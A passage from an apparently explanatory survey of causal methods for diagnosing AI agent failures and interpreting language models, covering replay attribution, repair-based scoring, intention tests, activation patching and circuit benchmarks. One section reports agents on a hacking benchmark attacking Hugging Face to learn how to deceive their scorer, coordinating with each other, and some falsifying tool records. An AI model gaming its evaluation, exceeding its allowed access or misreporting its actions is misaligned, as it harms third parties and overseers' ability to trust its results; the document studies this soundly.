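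Shah tested this on a synthetic model in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published total of 0.91 implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The outcome is bad in 9% of runs with neither step held fixed, in 30% with one held fixed, and in all runs with both held fixed. A step contributes 0.21 if the program fixes it first and 0.70 if it fixes it second, an average of 0.455. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about zero for a third step that had no influence. The contrastive estimates would be 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61, far more than the total. In another synthetic model, only the middle of three steps mattered, and the point-of-commitment rule identified it.

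These checks show that the calculations work when the causes are few and known. Shah reports no test of how often the method finds the right step in real failures, and the demonstrations use simulated tools.

The refund example shows one way a real run could differ from the synthetic ones. When the program fixes the tool call and redraws the decision, the agent may decide against a refund, but the program will issue it anyway. The chance of a refund is 100% whenever the call is fixed, 90% when only the decision is fixed, and 36% when neither is. The Shapley values are 0.37 for the tool call and 0.27 for the decision, so the tool call again gets most of the blame, which Shah calls a "category error". Shapley values suit two mistakes the agent could have made independently, but they can mislead when one step merely carries out another.

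### Steps that could have repaired the run

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, look for the cause by trying to repair the failure. A language model writes K new versions of a step, the later steps run again, and a checker determines whether the final result is now correct. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is

CRS(sᵢ) = max over k = 1, …, K of 1[the run succeeds with the k-th rewrite of step i],

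which is 1 if any rewrite repairs the run and 0 if none does. With K = 3, they repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs on school mathematics, programming and two sets of web research questions.

If a score marks a step as responsible when any rewrite of it repairs the run, the result depends heavily on how many rewrites are tried. Suppose each rewrite has a 10% chance of repairing the run, whichever step it replaces, because the agent gets another try. With ten rewrites per step, a given step will look responsible 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With three, this falls to 27%, but at least one step will look responsible in 96% of ten-step runs (1 − 0.9³⁰).

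The actual success rates were much higher than one in ten. In a separate comparison, Bonagiri and colleagues rewrote each of 825 steps from 100 failed mathematics runs five times. At least two of the five rewrites worked at 615 of these steps, or about six steps per run. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that most repaired runs have only one or two responsible steps. The statement may refer to the main experiments, which used fewer rewrites, and the comparison may have used a selected group of steps.

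Changing a step can reliably repair a failure even if that step didn't cause it. For example, an agent might misread a price in its second step and then calculate correctly with the wrong number. Rewriting the eighth step to reread the question and correct the price could fix the total, even though the mistake came from the second step. Redrawing the eighth step with the original agent would probably not help, because an agent that never rereads the question would keep using the wrong price. The repair is useful to someone who wants to add a checking step, but it could mislead someone who wants to know why the agent went wrong.

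Bonagiri and colleagues did check several other ways in which a repair could be spurious:

- The rewriting model sees the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Hiding the answer lowered the share of successful rewrites from 62.6% to 41.4% on one set of research questions and from 64.7% to 58.7% on the other. It made almost no difference in mathematics, and in programming the share rose.
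- They read 30 repairs from each set of research questions. Of those they could judge, 20 of 22 and 25 of 29 were genuine.
- They repeated the whole procedure three times on 12 failed mathematics runs and repaired 7, 8 and 6 of them.

Their precision measure, which ranges from 68% to 84%, is less informative. It counts a step as correctly identified if some rewrite of it repairs the run, which is almost the same condition that made the step look responsible. Only the programming tasks involved running the repaired version. For the other three sets, a language model predicted the outcome, so those scores again depend on a model's judgement.

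None of these controls compares rewriting a step with letting the original agent retry it. If 12 of 20 rewrites lead to success, but so do 10 of 20 retries, the content of the rewrite has contributed little. A developer could also rewrite steps that should be irrelevant, to measure how often any change at all makes the run succeed.

In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) make a more specific change. They look for false claims in a science agent's reasoning, replace them with corrections from the literature, freeze everything before the edit and let the agent continue. The corrections rest on evidence from outside the run, so we learn more about the false claim from a repair. The system repaired 65 of 141 failures, but some of those repairs may have been luck, because it keeps trying edits until one works or its budget runs out.

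### What makes replay difficult

Replay requires putting the agent back in the situation it was in. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank replay as stronger evidence than tracing which information a step used, but note that a text log is often not enough to replay from. The environment may have hidden state, an operation such as sending an email may be irreversible, and outside services may have changed since. Developers need snapshots of the environment or simulated tools like Shah's. If they use simulated tools, the result applies to the simulation.

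Reruns also diverge by chance. Even with random sampling turned off, a hosted model can respond differently to the same input, because rounding errors depend on which other requests the server is processing. Shah therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions. A local model replays exactly if it handles one request at a time and uses a fixed random seed. Reusing the same random numbers after an intervention, as in the Gumbel-max method, would separate the effect of a step from the effect of later random draws. But once two runs contain different text, their later draws no longer correspond, and Shah leaves this problem open.

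When another model writes the replacement step, it may change more than the supposed error. The new text could be clearer or more confident than the agent's own, and the agent might continue differently for that reason. As a control, the same model could paraphrase the original step and leave the error in. If the paraphrase repairs the run as often as the correction does, fixing the error was not what repaired it.

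The computation needed rises steeply with the length of the run. Redrawing every step of a 50-step run 20 times takes 25,500 new steps. Shapley values need even more computation, because each random order of the steps takes up to 1,000 reruns at the same sample size, and a stable average requires many orders. Bonagiri and colleagues paid only about $0.05 to $0.15 per successful repair, but their mathematics runs had about eight steps, and they executed few of the repaired runs.

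### What an agent was trying to achieve

Finding the decisive step does not explain why the agent took it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by a counterfactual. When an agent takes action a and outcome o follows, the agent intended o if some other action a′ would have suited it equally well had a′ also been certain to bring about o.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the garage is worth £20,000 to him and the insurance pays £50,000, so the fire gains him £30,000. If he were certain to receive the payment anyway, leaving the garage alone would gain him £50,000, and he would have no reason to start the fire. He therefore intended to collect the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would gain him nothing and he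 would still prefer the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect.

An agent may also have several reasons for an action, so guaranteeing one outcome might not change its choice. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would change it if all were guaranteed together.

The definition suggests a way to test what an AI agent values, even though values can't be observed directly. Researchers can guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues applied this test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When they placed a coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its running. An agent trained with coins in many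 places stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it.

They also tried prompt edits on GPT-4. When instructed to make a user say "banana", the model hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user had mentioned an apple. The apple was a control, showing that the model was not reacting to just any fruit.

In another exchange, the test gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. A more natural explanation is that the added sentence made the danger more obvious. The edit was supposed to guarantee an outcome, but it also gave the model new information about the request.

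Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their definition when the agent chooses the best action under every intervention and changes its behaviour only for a strict gain. Real language models meet these conditions approximately at best. The tester also has to understand the situation as the agent does, since a guarantee may not change the agent's behaviour if the agent doesn't believe it.

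### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it, and stealing the answers seems to have mattered less.

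The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they discussed at length how to fool the scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the secret string that counted as a solution, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

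This last fact comes close to a naturally occurring version of the test that Ward and colleagues propose. The agents attacked even though they could already get the string, so they probably did not attack in order to get it. They might still have wanted worked solutions that would look legitimate, though many were confident that none existed for their tasks.

The timing is weaker evidence. Activity directed at Hugging Face fell after the agents found nothing useful about the scorer, as one would expect if METR's account is right. But many runs ended at about the same time, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, and this alone would have reduced the activity.

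The records should also be treated with caution, because a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced it, as the experiments with hints showed. The investigators used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified records of tool use, although the falsifications they found were small tests, and the agents in the transcripts showed little interest in disguising their reasoning.

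The investigators could not test METR's explanation by rerunning the main model involved, because they could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The explanation is testable and the agents' own words support it considerably, but that evidence is observational.

A suitable experiment would place copies of the agents in a simulation of the same situation. One group would receive an accurate description of the scorer, another worked solutions, and a third irrelevant documents of similar length. If METR is right, the description should prevent most attacks and the irrelevant documents should not. The results from the group with worked solutions would be harder to interpret, because an agent that has a solution no longer needs to deceive the scorer. Some agents might attack in every group, since METR found that many had joined partly out of a general inclination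 to help the others. To test that reason, the researchers would have to run some agents alone.

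## Testing whether an internal component causes a behaviour

Editing a prompt or replaying a step shows what a model's output depends on, but not which part of the network is responsible. To find that part, researchers with access to the weights use activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with an original prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a changed prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The procedure has five steps:

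1. Run the model on the original prompt and store the activations of the components under study, such as the output of every attention head.
2. Run the model on the changed prompt and record its output.
3. Run it on the changed prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one.
4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards the original.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other components.

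Suppose that the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 4 on the original prompt and −2 on the changed prompt, and that copying one head's output into the changed run raises it to 2.5. The share of the gap that the patch restores is

(patched − changed) / (original − changed) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 75%.

The head clearly affects the answer, but that doesn't mean it is responsible for 75% of it, because the percentages for several heads can add up to far more than 100%. The 75% figure also depends on choices the researcher made before the experiment.

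### Which prompts to compare

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in" as the original prompt. Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian translation locates components that deal with the language. The first comparison would miss a head that raises the logits of all place names, because the head does the same thing in both runs.

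Even within one task, patching results can depend on which word is changed. Zhang and Nanda tested this on the names task in GPT-2 small, with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", patching detected only one of the model's three name mover heads. When they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every version of the method detected all three. Someone who ran only the first experiment might have concluded that the other two heads did not matter.

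Multiple-choice questions pose a similar problem, because a model has to choose an option and then output its letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) change prompts in two ways, by swapping either the correct letter or the correct content. Their probes suggest that models choose the option before finding its letter, so a component could matter for one kind of swap but not the other.

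### How to score the change

The same patch can appear to have a large effect or none, depending on how a researcher scores it. The table shows three scores for the example above and for a weaker patch that raises the logit difference only to −0.5. In both cases, "Paris" and "Rome" are assumed to be the only possible answers.

| Logit difference after patching | Share restored, by logit difference | Share restored, by probability of "Paris" | Share restored, by whether "Paris" wins |
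|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 75% | 93% | 100% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 30% | 0% |

When many components each contribute a little, a score that records only which answer wins can make the one component that changes the winner look solely responsible. Probabilities exaggerate effects near the point where the winner changes and understate them elsewhere. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

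Measuring probabilities can also miss components that make the answer worse. GPT-2 small has two such heads for the names task. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the changed prompt had reduced the probability of the original answer to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to stand out from the other heads. Both heads stood out when measured by the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

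The logit difference can also rise when a patch only damages the model. If the damage makes "Paris" and "Rome" equally likely, the difference rises from −2 to 0, and the patch appears to restore 33% of the gap without supplying any information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than the other scores, but recommend checking the two logits separately.

### What to put in place of an activation

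Ablation similarly requires choosing what to replace a head's output with. Setting the output to zero removes everything the head contributes, including any part that is the same on every input. Replacing it with its average, or with its value on another input (resampling), removes only what varies between inputs. Zeros are also more likely to put later layers into a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

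Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that the choice between zero ablation and resampling can determine which circuit counts as correct. They examined a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program, which reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the characters' positions. The program needs this information, so setting the connection to zero breaks the program. Resampling, which replaces the connection's value with its value on another input, has no effect because the positions are the same in every input. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

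Three automatic methods for finding circuits had looked worse than they were because other researchers had judged these resampling-based methods against a circuit defined by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used resampling both to define the circuit and to run the methods, and applied all three methods to connections, each found the circuit perfectly.

Researchers usually test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's logit difference remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. The published circuit for the names task in GPT-2 small had scored 87%, but Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes to the test changed the score. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it, in one version to a median well above 100%, while ablating at every word position lowered it.

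The order of the arithmetic also affects the circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. If the researcher averages first and then divides the circuit's average by the model's, the circuit scores 100%, even though it doesn't match the model on either prompt. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit also matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

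Later work has also found scores far from 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia-70m with a logit difference about 3.5 times that of the full model, and one in a Gemma model that recovered only 7%. The Gemma circuit probably scored low because the full mechanism includes many more features. A circuit can score far above 100% when it leaves out components that work against the behaviour.

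### Necessary and sufficient components

The procedure described above copies activations from the original run into the changed run, which researchers call denoising. They can also copy activations from the changed run into the original run, which they call noising. The two directions test different claims:

- A component is sufficient, for a given pair of prompts, if restoring its original activation in the changed run brings back the original behaviour. Denoising tests this.
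- A component is necessary if giving it the activation from the changed prompt breaks the behaviour in the original run. Noising tests this.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score chatbots' responses during training, uses the same division, with noising as the default.

Three invented networks show why the results can differ. In each, heads A and B both feed the output. The table shows the logit difference for each combination of heads with activations from the original prompt.

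| Heads with original activations | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed | Effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A only | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| B only | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Neither | −2 | −2 | −2 |

To test head A by noising, the researcher compares the first row with the third. To test it by denoising, the researcher compares the last row with the second. In the first network, either head is enough, so noising one head changes nothing, although replacing both reverses the answer. Denoising either head restores 100% of the gap. In the second network, noising either head breaks the behaviour, but denoising one head alone restores nothing. Both tests detect both heads only in the third network.

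A component that is sufficient to restore a behaviour may still depend on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Inserting the neuron's activation from this run into a run on random words brings back "Prize", because the activation already contains the results of the earlier steps. The neuron could not have produced that activation without the head.

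In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) patched in both directions in models that judge whether an image and a question together describe something safe. One pair of questions about the same picture of a drop was "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" Patching shifted the verdict at the position of the changed word in early layers and at the final position in later layers.

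The results at the two ends of this pattern are nearly guaranteed. Replacing the embedding of the changed word before the first layer is the same as editing the prompt, and replacing the final activation after the last layer copies the other run's answer. The useful finding is where the change occurs between these two points. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues claim only that these activations can influence the verdict. They say that showing the activations are necessary would take further interventions, and that a weak effect at one position does not rule out information spread over several.

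### Causes that a single test misses

Philosophers have long discussed cases like the first network. In 1973, David Lewis defined causal dependence by two conditions: if the cause occurred, the effect would occur, and if the cause did not occur, the effect would not occur. In a case of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would shatter it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so its breaking depends on neither throw. In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The breaking does not depend on Suzy's throw, even though her rock broke the bottle.

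In 2005, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that allows the test to hold other variables, within limits, at values they did not actually have. For example, if Billy does not throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on whether Suzy throws. Denoising does something similar for the two heads, because B already has its activation from the changed prompt when the researcher restores A.

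*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers have adopted the counterfactual theory of causation without guarding against cases where several causes produce the same effect. A network layer contains many simultaneously active components, and some are likely to have similar effects. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a third that predicts country names. If the third neuron is near its maximum, removing either input alone will hardly change it. A researcher could then overlook both inputs, although testing on more varied text might separate their effects.

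Mueller argues that accepting a few missed components is risky, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The omissions would then be systematic, and researchers could misjudge what the network uses.

It is less clear how often this happens. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that effects in neural networks usually add up, as in the third network above. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the connections in language model circuits into the three types and reports that the "either is enough" type typically links backup paths for the same function. The paper identifies this type by comparing the results of noising and denoising, so the type may include components that are only partly redundant.

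### When another component takes over

The backup heads in GPT-2 small come close to a case of preemption, because they contribute little until a researcher ablates the name movers. McGrath and colleagues described such self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). According to Heimersheim and Nanda, that study found that other components made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

If a head contributes 3 to the logit difference and later backup heads restore 70% of that when it is ablated, the difference falls by only 0.9. This drop correctly measures the effect of removing the head, but it understates the head's contribution in an ordinary run by 70%. A researcher can measure that contribution by blocking only the head's direct path to the output and holding the later heads at their usual values, so that they cannot compensate.

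Mueller says that when a component has a backup, simple ablation will find the main component but miss the backup. This is true only if the backup compensates partially. If it compensates fully, ablating the main component doesn't change the behaviour, and the researcher misses both. Heimersheim and Nanda are fairly optimistic because this compensation, called self-repair, is usually partial, and 30% of a large effect is often still visible. If the original effect was small, what remains may be too small to see.

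### Dependence along a chain

An output can depend on B, and B on A, without the output depending on A. Mueller repeats a philosopher's example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it.

Ablation can miss a component whose effects cancel out. Suppose component A activates B, which adds 2 to the logit difference, and also activates D, which subtracts 2. Ablating B lowers the logit difference by 2, but ablating A switches off both B and D, so the logit difference doesn't change. A researcher who keeps only components whose ablation changes the output will then miss A, even though B would never be active without it.

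If B depends on A and the output depends on B, then the output depends on A, provided that every path from A to the output passes through B and A can produce every value that B can take. Mueller doubts that these conditions often hold for single neurons, heads or autoencoder features. They are more plausible for the whole residual stream after a layer, but the whole stream is much harder to interpret.

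Mueller found missing steps of this kind in a published circuit for how Pythia-70m predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. The circuit included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but it didn't show what activated this feature. Mueller then searched for components that affected the feature instead of the final prediction, and found a chain of earlier features. Those in the first layer detected particular numbers, those in the next detected sequences of numbers, and later ones detected increasing sequences. The search also found features for citations in square brackets, which may reflect the sample texts more than how the model counts. Keeping every such step would soon make the circuit unreadable, so Mueller recommends using more varied data to filter out the incidental ones.

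### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers have also hoped that finding where a model stores a fact would show where to change it. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used patching to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers, as it processes the last word of the subject. In 2023, Hase and colleagues reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the places with the strongest patching effects were not the most effective places to edit.

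This finding refutes the assumption that patching results identify the best place to edit, but not the claim about which layer supplies a fact. Patching shows which activations carry information that affects the answer to a prompt, whereas editing requires weights that a researcher can change to produce a new answer. Even if layer 15 supplies the fact, an edit in layer 10 can change what layer 15 receives, and an edit in layer 20 can overwrite what layer 15 adds. Mueller raises the possibility that patching misses some causes, and that this explains part of the mismatch between patching and editing results.

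Later work made the location less certain. Meng and colleagues had made the changed prompt by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than when they replaced the subject with a similar one. They suspect that noise disrupts other parts of the model. In the names task, for example, the name movers normally attended much more to the right name than to the wrong one, but with noise they attended to both almost equally.

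Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring layers at once. In most of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, restoring layers together produced a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the layers' separate effects, and patching single layers gave only a weak peak. Zhang and Nanda do not call the original results illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks replacing words gave the sharper peak. But the combined effect of five layers is not evidence that any one of them stores the fact. Someone who wants to edit a fact should therefore test edits at several layers and compare the results.

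### The cost of testing combinations

Testing components together would reveal redundant causes, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size. Pythia-1b has 128 attention heads. Testing them one at a time takes 128 patched runs per prompt pair, while testing every pair of heads takes 8,128 and every group of three 341,376. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible groups of any size.

A method that needs fewer runs is to ablate the most important head, search again among the rest, and repeat. Finding ten heads this way takes 1,235 runs. It works well for backup heads, whose effects become visible once the regular head is ablated. But if two heads are fully redundant, ablating either one alone has no effect in the first round, so there is no basis for choosing either one first.

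Patching every head in both directions takes only 256 runs and detects both heads in all three networks above. Chen and colleagues build on this to classify connections. They treat a connection found only by noising as one of several that are all needed, one found only by denoising as one of several that are each enough, and one found by both as having an additive effect. The cut-offs for the two directions have to match. In the third network, each head accounts for 50% of the gap in either direction. With a cut-off of 40% for noising and 60% for denoising, only noising would detect them, and we would wrongly conclude that both heads are needed.

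Tests that replace or restore one head at a time can miss heads that contribute to a behaviour. Suppose the behaviour requires either heads A and B together or heads C and D together. Replacing one head in the original run doesn't remove the behaviour, because the other pair still works. Restoring one head in the changed run doesn't bring the behaviour back, because its partner is still missing. Chen and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that each group of components feeds directly into the output.

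Path patching is more specific than ordinary patching because it lets a replaced activation reach only one chosen component. It can distinguish a head that affects the output through a second head from one that affects the output directly, with the second head only strengthening its signal. Ordinary patching gives the same results in both cases. But Pythia-1b has 7,680 possible connections between heads in different layers, and nearly two quadrillion paths that pass through at most one head per layer, excluding the MLPs. Researchers therefore usually narrow the search with ordinary patching and test only a few paths.

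### How well current methods find circuits

Research groups used to test their methods on different prompts and with different scores, which made their results hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to fix this. It covers the names task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, using models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt comes with a fixed set of altered versions, which removes one of the choices that Miller and colleagues had found so influential.

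The benchmark measures faithfulness, f, for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than a network with everything ablated, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Mueller and colleagues combine the results in two ways:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. Higher is better, and values above 1 are possible because a circuit can leave out components that hurt performance.
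- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. It penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse, and 0 is best.

The leading methods mostly build on attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection without running a separate experiment for each one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports how three teams tried to improve on these methods. The table gives some of the CMD scores, with a dash where there was no result.

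| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Colours, Llama 3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching with average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching with paired prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The same, with gradients averaged between the two inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
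| Selecting connections with consistent effects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – |

On the names task, the best methods leave almost no room for improvement by this measure. Simple attribution patching still had the lowest scores in the table on the colour questions and the hard science questions, though no team submitted a result for the hard science questions. Path scoring did very well on GPT-2 small but poorly on Qwen, so a method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another. For CPR, combining several methods worked best on the names task in GPT-2 small, scoring 2.43 compared with 2.30 for patching each connection directly.

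A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find where a network represents a particular variable, such as the position of the correct option. Methods trained with labelled examples did best on this part, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons. One team in the shared task made further gains with non-linear methods.

A good CMD score does not show that a method has found the right circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained a network to perform the names task using a known circuit. When Arad and colleagues compared methods on this network, the best reached an AUROC of 0.81 for distinguishing connections inside the circuit from those outside it. Faithfulness also doesn't measure whether a method has found redundant parts. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, a circuit with only one of them matches the model perfectly, and a method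 that looks for the smallest faithful circuit will leave the other out.

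## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, but not what they compute. Two people could agree on every component of a circuit for addition and still disagree about the order in which it adds the numbers. To test a claim about what the parts compute, a researcher writes down a simple algorithm, proposes where in the network each of its variables is represented, and changes the same variable in the algorithm and the network. If the network carries out the algorithm, both should give the same answer after every change.

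### Matching an algorithm to a network

A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if both respond in the same way to matching interventions. Geiger and colleagues describe the algorithm as a simplification that merges the network's many variables into a few but accurately represents what it keeps.

The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the algorithm on one input, the base b, but gives a variable V the value it has on another input, the source s. The algorithm's output is then A(b; V ← V(s)).

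Doing the same in the network requires an alignment map, which says which part of the activations stands for which variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, define it as a reversible function φ that rewrites a layer's activations as an equally long list of new coordinates. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to V and proceeds as follows:

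1. Run the network on b and on s, and save the layer's activations, h_b and h_s.
2. Apply φ to both.
3. Take the coordinates for V from φ(h_s) and all the others from φ(h_b).
4. Apply the inverse of φ to the combined list, which gives new activations h*.
5. Put h* into the base run, let the later layers continue as usual, and compare the network's answer with the algorithm's.

Ordinary activation patching is the special case in which φ leaves the activations unchanged and the researcher swaps whole neurons or heads.

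Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the two answers match. For n pairs,

IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[N(bᵢ; h ← h*ᵢ) = A(bᵢ; V ← V(sᵢ))],

where N is the network's answer and 1[…] is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Even a score of 100% is weaker than causal abstraction in the strict sense, which covers every value a variable could take. Swaps only produce values that arise from actual inputs, and the score compares only the final answers.

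### Choosing test pairs

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a, b and c. One hypothesis is that it first stores a + b and then adds c, and another is that it first stores b + c and then adds a. Both methods give the right total for every input, so a researcher cannot tell from the network's answers alone which one it uses. The researcher has found a location in a middle layer that affects the answer, and wants to know what it stores.

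The table shows what different hypotheses predict when the base is (1, 2, 3) and the researcher replaces the location's contents with those from a source (a′, b′, c′).

| What the location holds | Predicted answer | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | a′ + b′ + c | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | a + b′ + c′ | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| b alone | a + b′ + c | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 |
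| The total | a′ + b′ + c′ | 15 | 16 |

With the first source, an answer of 12 rules out the last two hypotheses but supports the first two equally. Changing one number in that source makes it possible to tell the first two apart.

The two main hypotheses agree whenever a′ − a = c′ − c. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, this condition holds for 6.7% of pairs, so a network that stores a + b would score 100% under the first hypothesis and 6.7% under the second. But if every test input consists of three consecutive numbers, the condition holds for every pair, and both hypotheses score 100%. A high score may therefore be due to the choice of pairs, so researchers need to work out each hypothesis's predictions before they run the experiment and include enough pairs on which those predictions differ.

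Pairs for which a hypothesis predicts no change are useful too. The source (2, 1, 8) has the same a + b as the base, so the answer should stay at 6 under the first hypothesis and rise to 10 under the second. However, swapping a location that the network never uses would also leave the answer at 6, so the researcher also needs pairs for which the hypothesis predicts a change.

Some rival explanations give the same predictions for every pair of inputs. If the location holds a and b separately instead of their sum, swapping the whole location still gives a′ + b′ + c. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher has to swap smaller parts of the location. If one part holds a, replacing only that part with its value from (4, 5, 7) should give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

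### Learning where a variable is

A variable may be spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Suppose the middle layer has two neurons with the values

n₁ = 0.6(a + b) + 0.8c and n₂ = 0.8(a + b) − 0.6c,

and the last layer computes 1.4n₁ + 0.2n₂, which equals a + b + c. The base (1, 2, 3) gives activations of (4.2, 0.6), and the source (4, 5, 7) gives (11, 3). Swapping only the first neuron produces an answer of 15.52, and swapping only the second produces 6.48. Neither is close to the 12 that the a + b hypothesis predicts, although the hypothesis is true.

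The swap works along the direction R = (0.6, 0.8). The position along this direction is 3 for the base and 9 for the source, which are exactly their values of a + b. The formula for the swap is

h* = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b),

where Rᵀh is the position of h along R. Here h* is (7.8, 5.4), and the network answers 12.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically:

1. The researcher writes the algorithm and chooses a variable, a layer, a position in the text, and the number of directions k.
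2. For many pairs of inputs, a program runs the algorithm with the variable swapped and records its answer as the target.
3. The search starts with k random directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others.
4. It performs the swap along these directions, runs the later layers, and measures the loss, −log p(target), where p is the probability the network gives to the target.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the directions to reduce the loss. The network's own weights stay fixed.
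6. The researcher measures IIA on new pairs, and usually repeats the search at other layers and positions.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models represent months in a circle, so the model might move around a circle of twelve. Or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

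The search found the step where the model combines the two inputs. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month had the predicted effect almost every time. After that MLP, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while the IIA for the resulting month rose to 100%. The results for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition were similar.

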